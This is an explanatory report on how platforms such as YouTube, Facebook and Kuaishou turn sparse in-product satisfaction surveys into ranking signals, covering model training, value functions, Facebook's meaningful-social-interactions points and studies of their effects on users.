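# In-product satisfaction surveys as training signals: response bias, gaming and in-chat ratings

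## What are in-product satisfaction surveys, and why did platforms adopt them?

An in-product satisfaction survey is a short question that a platform asks a small share of its users, inside the product, about what they have just seen. For example, YouTube may ask a viewer who finishes a video to rate it from one to five stars. It then asks viewers who give one or two stars why the rating was so low, and those who give four or five what made the video good, such as whether it was inspirational or meaningful. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on YouTube's recommendation system, explained the survey in a 2021 company blog post. YouTube uses the answers to measure "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars.

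Nobody fills out a survey on every video, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to estimate how everyone else would have answered, and uses those estimates in its recommendations. Surveys about specific items are common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of academics and platform staff, where five of the seven platforms present said they were already using them.

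### Engagement, surveys and controls

Most of the vocabulary also comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item such as a post or video, including clicks, likes, comments and minutes watched. An item-level survey asks about one specific item, like YouTube's star rating or Facebook's "Is this post worth your time?" A user-level survey asks about a person's overall experience. YouTube, for example, has asked viewers to tick what they had experienced on their homepage that day, with "too many 'clickbait' videos" among the options. A user control is a setting that changes what the person will see, such as following an account, blocking one, or pressing "see less like this". In October 2026, Facebook added another control, a chatbot prompt through which users add or remove interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

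The distinctions between surveys, controls and engagement are partly convention. A like button could be classed as a control, but Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement because other users can see a like and because controls act on the feed directly. The words "see less" have appeared both in survey questions and on buttons.

Who supplies these signals matters more to anyone who wants to learn from them. A like button or a "see less" button is always there, and the people who press it choose themselves. A small fraction of users and items commonly accounts for most of the engagement on a platform, and at most platforms only a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following. With a survey, the platform picks users at random and asks them about randomly chosen items. The resulting data are sparse, but they start from a random sample of the whole audience. People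 can still ignore the question, so low response rates can reintroduce self-selection.

In YouTube's early years, every video had a five-star rating that anyone could click at any time. In September 2009 the company published a chart of the results in *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, and nearly everything had five stars. One star came a very distant second, and The AppsLab's *What's the Best Way to Collect Ratings?* (2009) described the use of two, three and four stars as negligible. YouTube's explanation was that great videos prompt people to act and anything less leaves them indifferent. When the company replaced the stars with thumbs in its 2010 redesign, it told eWeek that viewers had given more than 90 percent of videos five stars and most of the rest one. The later survey uses the same five-star scale, but it also reaches viewers who would not have rated a video unprompted.

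### Why engagement was not enough

YouTube first based its recommendations on popularity and clicks, but a click doesn't show whether the viewer liked the video. In Goodrow's example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. Several such clicks in a row look like strong interest, even though each video disappointed the fan. YouTube therefore added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20 percent.

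A less obvious fault of watch time is that it counts viewing as a success even when people later regret it. Goodrow described staying up late watching random videos when the time could have gone into learning a language. Arab News reported in late 2017 that Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials were a waste.

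Research on regret supports the worry. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for a week and surveyed them after 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using productivity apps. The sample was small and mostly undergraduates, and since the same people reported both the gap and the regret, a bad mood could have affected both answers. But the result fits a much larger study that Ahmed and colleagues cite, by Lukoff and colleagues, which found that duration predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt across 86,402 sessions of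 app use. Asking users might therefore help platforms tell a planned half-hour from an accidental one, which they cannot do from a log of minutes alone.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more, on average, with Facebook posts that come close to breaking its rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. Cunningham and colleagues quote this as part of their evidence that engagement and quality often diverge.

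Platforms also had a technical reason to survey users, because the predictions used to rank a feed can favor different posts. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) gives the example of a Facebook user who is more likely to "like" a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. Which post goes first depends on how much a comment is worth relative to a like, and data on likes and comments can't determine that. Facebook said its aim was long-term value to the person, and it measured this by asking people which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time.

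Despite this, platforms kept using engagement to rank content, and they had commercial reasons to do so. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Platforms added surveys to engagement-based ranking to correct it.

### From star ratings to "worth your time"

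Facebook described its early program in February 2016 in Zhang and Chen's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*. They reported that over a thousand people rated their experience every day on a "Feed Quality Panel", and that the company surveyed tens of thousands more around the world each day. People gave each story one to five stars for how much they had wanted to see it in their feed. From then on, Facebook ranked stories by both the probability that a person would want to see the story near the top of their feed and the probability that they would like, comment on, click or share it.

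In 2018 Facebook reorganised ranking around "meaningful social interactions", a metric built mainly on engagement between people. It expanded its survey program again in 2019. In May, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that Facebook would use "worth your time" survey answers to rank links, and in August the company extended this to photos and videos. It also asked people who their closest friends were and how much they cared about particular Pages and groups. A July 2020 update used surveys and other signals to help predict what people would *not* want to see.

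With its April 2021 additions, Facebook would ask people which posts they found inspirational and whether they wanted more or fewer posts about topics such as cooking, sports or politics. It would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* argued that surveys give a more complete picture than engagement because they are largely separate from people's immediate reactions to a post.

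YouTube moved on a similar schedule. According to Arab News, it added a satisfaction measure to its recommendations in January 2017, though a spokeswoman cited in Fortune (2019) dated the shift towards satisfaction to 2016. YouTube was then surveying nearly 10 percent of its users. One version of the question asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The company also gave less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down, on the ground that people press them for different reasons. By 2021 it was publicly describing valued watchtime and the star survey.

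### What Meta and YouTube say in 2026

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) is the most detailed recent account from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Every day, Meta surveys viewers in randomly chosen sessions on Reels, Facebook's short-video product, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Videos with high predicted ratings get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with low ones move down. The question has changed since 2019, and viewers can still regret an evening spent watching videos that match their interests.

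Meta's other public documents give surveys less prominence. On a general page about Feed ranking, undated but still online in March 2026, Meta sorts its main predictions into three groups by how useful they are, and puts "worth your time" in the second. The system cards it updated in June 2026, which are public summaries of how each feed works, list no survey predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* covers predictions such as how likely a person is to scroll past a post or click "Show more". Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* includes a prediction of how likely a person is to enjoy a post, but the signals it lists for this are likes, comments, reshares, time spent and the type of media. The cards cover only some of the significant predictions, so an omission is weak evidence that Meta doesn't use surveys. For example, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* leaves out the survey model that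 the company's engineers had described five months earlier. Outsiders can therefore establish that Meta uses surveys, but not how much weight it gives them.

YouTube's account of how it uses satisfaction surveys is more consistent but no more precise. YouTube lists the surveys in its help pages among the primary signals for recommendations, alongside watch history, likes, dislikes and "not interested" clicks. The system's two stated goals are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that the company does not want to assume all time is valuable, since a viewer may keep watching for a payoff that never comes. PPC Land, which reported the interview, noted that Beaupré gave no fixed weight for any signal because the weights vary between people and even for the same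 person over time. YouTube has published no figures that outsiders could use to check this account.

### Labels, proxies and Goodhart's law

Platforms use these survey answers to train machine-learning models. A model learns to predict a label, meaning the right answer for a given case, from many past cases that are already labeled. In Facebook's closest-friends survey, the label was whether a person had named someone as a close friend, and the clues included appearing in the same photos and checking in at the same places. The company can then apply the model to people who never saw the survey. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and compares the model's predictions with them, which is the usual way to check whether a model works on cases it wasn't trained on.

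A predicted survey answer is a proxy. A company can compute it, and uses it to stand in for something it can't compute, which is whether the user's time was well spent. Optimising a proxy means repeatedly choosing whatever scores highest on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning that a measure tends to stop measuring well when people use it as a target. For example, clicks are a fair sign of interest until a platform ranks videos by them. Then a thumbnail that falsely promises match footage does as well as an accurate one, and uploaders have a reason to make more misleading thumbnails.

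Survey answers avoid that problem because viewers give them after watching. Engineers sometimes go further and treat the answers as the goal itself. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire data as sparse but high-quality because they directly reflect the user's true satisfaction. Even if that is right, platforms care about more than satisfaction. YouTube executives acknowledged in 2017 that if a user rated a moon-landing hoax video among the week's best, the system would recommend it more widely. By 2021 the company was using separate models, trained on the judgements of human evaluators, to demote such videos even if their fans reported being satisfied.

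Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change to the ranking helps. They assign users at random to the old or new version and compare the results. Meta tested its Reels survey model this way on more than 10 million users. The results can depend on how long the test runs. Cunningham and colleagues say a test before a launch typically lasts one to two weeks. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

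Developers of AI assistants use a reward model, which is similar to the satisfaction model, to score an assistant's answers, and they train the assistant to get higher scores. In-chat ratings are the thumbs, emoji reactions and stars that users give an assistant during a conversation. Like survey answers, they record what a few users thought of single items, and a developer can use them to train a model that scores all the others. When the thumb sits under every reply, though, the ratings have the same weakness as YouTube's old stars, because they come only from people who felt moved to press it.

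## How do a few survey answers become a score for every video or post?

A platform has to rank every video it might show, but it has survey answers about almost none of them. It therefore asks viewers a question after a random sample of views, turns the answers into labels, trains a model to predict the labels, and adds the predictions to the formula that orders the feed. Two companies, Meta and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, have described this process in detail. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes Kuaishou's system, EASQ.

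### From a view to a label

Meta shows its Reels survey in randomly chosen viewing sessions. Kuaishou adds the condition that the user must have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. Its question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", then appears at the bottom of the player, and the user taps "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The last option is there so that people without a clear opinion don't have to guess. The viewing condition excludes people who have seen too little to judge, but it also means Kuaishou never asks people about videos they swipe away at once. The model has to extrapolate to those from videos that people stayed with.

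Platforms then convert the answers into a form a model can learn from. Meta reduces its five-point scale to yes or no, which makes the modelling easier and removes some of the noise in how people use the scale. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything below a 4 on such scales, so the cutoff matters. If a 4 counts as a yes, a question that draws mostly 4s and 5s will label nearly everything as good. Kuaishou instead uses pairs of videos, training its model to score a video rated "satisfied" above one rated "dissatisfied".

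Labels are very scarce. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5 percent of video views, and users respond less than 2 percent of the time. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, while the company has a watch time for every view. Someone who watched 100 videos a day would see the question about every other day and, at those rates, answer it fewer than four times a year. Kuaishou could ask more often, but each question interrupts the viewing.

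### Training the satisfaction model

No user answers enough surveys for a platform to learn their tastes from those answers alone, so the satisfaction model pools answers across users. Its inputs describe the user (what they have watched and liked before), the item (its topic, length and creator) and the context (the time of day and the device). Many models also use observed or predicted engagement with the item. The model outputs the probability *p* that the user would answer positively about the item.

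Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* · log *p* + (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the user's answer was positive and 0 if it was negative. If the answer was positive, a model that had predicted 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that had predicted 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a confident correct prediction lowers it. Over many answers, the total loss is smallest when the predictions match the true frequencies. If 70 percent of the answers from similar people about similar videos are positive, the best prediction is 0.7. Platforms can also multiply each answer's loss by a weight to correct for who responds, as Meta does.

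The trained model gives a score for any user and any video, including videos nobody has been asked about, and the platform optimises that score. A new cooking video can rise in the ranking before any viewer has judged it, because it resembles cooking videos that earlier viewers rated well. If the resemblance is misleading, the video still rises, and with so few surveys it may take a long time to collect enough answers to correct the model.

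### Adding the prediction to the value function

In a post about Instagram's Explore page, Meta (2023) published the general form of its value function, the formula that combines many predictions into one score:

value = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ − *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the predicted probabilities that the user will click on the item, like it or tap "see less", and each *w* is a weight that engineers choose. Real formulas are much longer. Meta says Facebook's Feed uses more than 100 prediction models. A survey prediction is added to the formula as one more term.

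This example uses invented numbers. Video A keeps people watching by promising a surprise at the end. Video B shows how to mend a bicycle tyre.

| Prediction | Weight | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Likes the video | 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Taps "see less" | −5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Score without the survey term** | | **0.70** | **0.57** |
| Would answer "satisfied" | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
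| **Score with the survey term** | | **0.90** | **0.92** |

Adding the survey term at a weight of 0.5 moves B from well behind A to just ahead. The survey answers don't show which weight is right, and at 0.4 A would still have won, by 0.86 to 0.85.

Engineers usually find the weights by experiment. Meta describes two methods for Explore. In Bayesian optimisation, a program tries different weights on live users to find those that most improve a chosen metric without pushing other metrics below set limits. This can take more than a month. The quicker method uses records of past experiments to estimate how a change in the formula would affect live results. In both methods, the weight of the survey answers depends on the metric the company chooses. If that metric is watch time, the survey term gets whatever weight produces the most watch time. Finding the best weights for long-term retention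 is harder. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can test only a few combinations in large, long experiments, and that estimates from ordinary usage data also reflect differences between users that have nothing to do with the ranking.

The value function also ranks only the videos that reach it. Explore starts with thousands of candidates, and a lighter model picks the best 100 for the heavy model to score. If the lighter model was trained only on engagement, it may discard the tyre video before any model predicts how satisfied people would be with it.

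### How good are the predictions?

At the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform said the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers was about 0.2, though it could be higher in certain cases. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the answers perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, in this case 4 percent. No model could predict some of the other 96 percent, because a person may judge the same video differently on a bad day.

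Such a low correlation limits how far apart the predictions can be. Suppose that 60 percent of answers are positive and that the model is calibrated, meaning that when it predicts 70 percent, 70 percent of people answer positively. The standard deviation of its predictions then equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the answers, 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.10. Most predictions would lie between 0.50 and 0.70. The gap of 0.30 between the two videos in the table would be unusual. With a more typical gap of 0.10, the survey term would need a weight above 1.3 to put the tyre video first.

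Even if a platform can't predict well how any one viewer will feel about any one video, its predictions can still improve results on average when it has many videos to choose from. With the same numbers, if the predictions follow a bell curve, showing only the 10 percent of videos with the highest predictions would raise the share of positive answers from 60 percent to about 77 percent.

That gain depends on the model staying accurate for the videos the new ranking promotes, which may differ from the ones people were surveyed about. Several platforms at the workshop had found that the same model worked better for some kinds of content than for others (cats and politics, for example) and better for some users. They thought they might need to run extra surveys where it did badly.

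### Meta's User True Interest Survey model

Meta's model for Reels, called UTIS for short, can be trained on scarce survey answers because it builds on Reels' large ranking model, which already predicts many kinds of behaviour from plentiful data. Meta's engineers put a small layer on top of that model. The layer takes the existing predictions as inputs, along with some new inputs describing the user's behaviour, the video and the user's interests, and learns from the survey answers which combinations go with a high rating. Because the layer is small, thousands of answers a day are enough to train it. The drawback is that its information about each video comes largely from predictions about engagement. If two videos have the same predicted watch time, likes and shares, the layer can distinguish them only by the new inputs.

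Mengxi Lv and six co-authors presented the underlying paper, *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback*, in a poster session for industry papers at RecSys, an academic conference on recommender systems, in September 2025. According to the paper, the model replaced rules that Meta had used to sort content into predefined interest clusters and infer people's interests from the clusters they had engaged with. Lv and co-authors argue that such rules easily fall into a feedback loop, because people can only engage with what the ranking shows them, and the system then treats that engagement as evidence of what they want.

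Meta compared both methods with actual survey answers:

| Measure | Old rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39 percent of the answers counted as a match. A method that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. So part of the improvement reflects how poor the old rules were, though UTIS is also well ahead of the constant guess. The figures also imply a correlation of about 0.41 between UTIS's yes-or-no predictions and the answers, compared with 0.14 for the old rules and the 0.2 described at the workshop as typical. Still, when UTIS predicts that a video is a match,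 users disagree more than a third of the time.

Meta uses UTIS's predictions both in the final ranking and earlier, when the system gathers candidates. In the final ranking, UTIS runs alongside the main model and supplies an extra input to the value formula. Using it earlier helps keep good videos from dropping out before the final ranking. At that stage, UTIS reorders the system's profile of each user's interests, and engineers train some of the candidate-finding models to imitate its predictions. Those models therefore learn from predictions of what people would say, not directly from survey answers.

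In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4 percent and low ratings fell 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose 5.2 percent, and violations of Meta's content rules fell 0.34 percent. Meta also reported better retention but gave no figure. The changes in ratings are the most direct evidence that the model works as intended, but they may not show a real benefit to users. Meta says it still needs to serve people with little engagement history better. This weakness is natural in a model that relies so heavily on engagement predictions.

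### Kuaishou's EASQ

Survey answers have to enter Kuaishou's ranking differently because a neural network computes the score. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how short-video platforms first combined their predictions with hand-made sums or products, and later replaced these formulas with neural networks that turn the predicted clicks, watch times, likes and so on into a single score. Engineers no longer have a formula to which they can add a survey term, so in EASQ the answers change the network itself during training.

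Survey answers would have little effect on the network if they were mixed in with the behavioural data. Each training example shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces its loss on that example. With 10,000 behavioural examples for every survey answer, the behavioural shifts far outweigh those from the answers. Counting each answer 10,000 times would restore the balance, but then one person's tap would shift the parameters as much as 10,000 views. Kuaishou's network also learns online, updating from live data while it serves users. The engineers warn that training the main model directly on such sparse answers can make it unstable.

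They therefore gave the answers their own set of parameters. A layer of the main network multiplies its inputs *x* by a large matrix *W* to get *Wx*. EASQ calculates a second quantity, *BAx*, from two thin matrices *A* and *B*. Developers often use this technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to fine-tune language models with less computing power. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, *W* holds a million numbers, while *A* and *B* together hold 16,000 at a rank of 8. A few survey answers can train this smaller set much more easily than the full matrix.

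Above this layer the network splits into two branches. The main branch learns to rank videos as users' behaviour suggests, and the satisfaction branch learns to rank them as the survey answers suggest. Both take *Wx* + *BAx* as input. Within this layer, training on behaviour changes only *W*, and training on survey answers changes only *A* and *B*, so each branch can use what the other has learned without overwriting it.

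Both branches train on pairs of videos with the same kind of loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred video − score of the other video)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred video scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on which video scores higher and by how much, which suits a ranking system.

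So far, the main branch gets information about satisfaction only through *BAx*. EASQ adds a third loss that pushes it towards the survey answers directly. The engineers adapted this from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Normally DPO compares the model with a frozen earlier copy, so that training doesn't pull it too far from sensible behaviour. A frozen copy would soon go out of date on a platform where tastes keep changing, so EASQ uses the satisfaction branch for the comparison:

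loss = −log σ(β · [log(*m*⁺ / *s*⁺) − log(*m*⁻ / *s*⁻)])

Here *m* is the main branch's output and *s* is the satisfaction branch's. The plus marks the video that the survey answers favoured, the minus marks the other, and β is fixed at 0.1. The loss falls when the main branch raises its output for the favoured video relative to the other. It has the strongest effect when the main branch separates the two videos less clearly than the satisfaction branch does, and the effect weakens as that difference shrinks. This loss changes only the main branch.

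The total training loss is the sum of all three losses, with adjustable weights on the two that use survey answers. Giving more weight to the DPO loss improved results up to a point and then made them worse. When the engineers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing LoRA hurt results the most. In offline comparisons, EASQ beat the strongest alternative by an average of about 3 percent on ranking measures based on survey answers. The alternatives included SAQRec, which trains a separate model to fill in the missing answers.

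When EASQ serves users, it ranks videos by the main branch's score alone. The satisfaction branch is used only in training, so survey answers affect the feed only through how they changed the main score during training.

Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1 percent of its main traffic, in two settings that the engineers call scenarios.

| Change compared with the existing system | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
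|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

These effects are much smaller than Meta's, but the two tests had different starting points, and Kuaishou was adding to a system its engineers describe as strong. The retention gain is tiny, and a week is a short time to measure it. Kuaishou nonetheless put EASQ into production, and *DrEM* (August 2026) still used a production version as the base for testing a further refinement.

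Shao and colleagues also built on EASQ. They had the network output its uncertainty along with each score, and trained it to be more uncertain about videos on which the predicted behaviours disagreed, such as one that people are likely to finish but unlikely to share. Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the order that behaviour suggested and the order that survey answers suggested. This suggests that behaviour is the poorest guide to satisfaction, and survey answers add the most, when the predicted behaviours disagree.

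When such cases were given more weight in training, a video that the user found satisfying came first in 53.1 percent of tests, up from 48.5 percent. This required no additional survey answers. A platform could also ask more of its questions about these videos, where an answer is likely to be most informative, as long as it corrected for the uneven sampling afterwards.

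## Does ranking by survey answers serve users better?

Platforms that rank partly by predicted survey answers report better survey answers and, in some tests, less misinformation. There is much less evidence that this leaves people better off. The longest public record comes from Facebook, largely because the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed many of its internal documents in 2021.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

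In 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less and less, and the company feared they might eventually stop using the platform. It responded with "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a points system for the ways people respond to one another. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) told users that ranking would now favour posts likely to start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve people's well-being, and expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

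Facebook put the first version together in just over a month, using surveys to help set the points. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, the company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded to them than about how. Facebook also looked at experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write in return. The points for the first half of 2018 were:

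| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, or roughly five words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, gives the same points except for RSVPs.

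So the surveys influenced the weights, but the weights still applied to forms of engagement. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to CNN that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A five-word comment earned 30 points whether it was an insult or congratulations, and even between strangers an insult of that length earned nine. The points for reshares also fit poorly with the survey answers. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare without a comment counted for as much as five likes, and one with a short comment for as much as thirty.

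In tests from August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, as the business needed. Its effects on how people felt were much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from the leaked documents. In a 2018 test against a holdback group, which kept the old version for comparison, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A starting share of 30 percent, for example, would rise to 30.15 percent. Other measures, such as whether the feed was relevant and showed people who mattered to the user, barely changed or showed no detectable change.

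Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdback group. With a sample that large, the average effect on individual users was probably very small. Even if only 5,000 of the 100,000 were in the holdback group, the survey would usually have detected a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. But the comparison can't detect anything that affected both groups equally, such as any change in what publishers posted.

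### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the site's ranking rewarded divisive posts. The BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti said staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

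Facebook's researchers took the complaint seriously, and one of them found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. Extending the analysis to 13 more publishers and sites showed that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. Political parties described similar pressure. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

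These accounts come from people with reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. Facebook's spokesman noted that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, the one the points table would create. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages.

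Facebook's own surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had become worse. This could be consistent with the small rise in top satisfaction scores. If publishers responded to the new ranking with angrier posts, feeds would have become worse for everyone, including the holdback group. The test would then show a slight advantage for the new ranking even though feeds had become worse overall.

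Facebook was slow to change the formula. Its data scientists focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to draw comments or shares from people further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo, said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In autumn 2020 Facebook planned to cut the "angry" reaction to zero points, after an earlier reduction to 1.5. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank civic posts. Surveys also contributed to these changes, because people kept telling Facebook that they saw too much politics.

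### The "worth your time" trials

The "worth your time" question comes closer to a test of survey-based ranking because users answer it about individual posts. In a 15-day trial in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to it to the ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so the drop wasn't simply the result the model was trained to produce. However, the trial covered only political content and provides little evidence about whether people felt better informed or more satisfied.

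A second experiment, described in leaked documents from 2022, worked the other way round. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from light negative feedback, such as a tap on the X in the corner of a post. Including the model in the ranking produced these changes compared with the control group:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Post is "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Post helps people understand political issues | +3.9% |
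| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

This experiment used survey answers only to judge the result. The training data came from the X button, which people rarely press. They use negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. The experiment is good evidence that feeds can improve by users' own account, but the improvement came from training on the X button, not on survey answers. It also shows that people's answers to "worth your time" can rise while inflammatory posts become less common.

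Ranking by survey answers doesn't always serve users better. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham, a former platform data scientist who led the workshop report, writes that platforms got mixed results from asking users for their preferences. Platforms were often disappointed to find that users felt fairly positive about content the company considered sensitive, such as nudity, bad language and partisan speech. A survey can show a platform what its users want, which may differ from what the platform or anyone else thinks they should see.

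### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested ranking by survey answers without a platform's help. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

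This table compares the engagement-based timeline with the chronological one, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
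| Reader wants tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked Twitter's selection slightly better than the chronological one. But the political tweets Twitter selected were angrier than those in the chronological timeline, and people wanted them less. The participants' choice of accounts to follow can't explain this difference, because the chronological timeline came from those accounts.

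The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of the roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based timeline. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets came from the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and the engagement-based one.

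This drawback may be avoidable. Participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke the ties by hostility instead of at random, the timeline had much less hostile content and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found no such narrowing. Participants' own arrangements of a limited pool of posts matched the engagement-maximising order less closely than a random order did, but had a similar level of exposure to opposing views.

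The third Twitter timeline was a simulation that nobody used, and half the tweets it chose from came from Twitter's own algorithm. A platform would have far more posts to choose from, possibly including civil ones from the other side. But the researchers had each person's real answer about every tweet, while a platform would have to rely mostly on weak predictions of those answers, so a real feed might capture only a small part of the improvement.

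### Field experiments with other rankings

Researchers have since published several experiments that changed real feeds for weeks or months. None of those below ranked posts by survey answers, but they show whether a feed that people rate more highly also does better in other ways.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. A platform that asked users only whether each post was worth their time could not detect such a shift.

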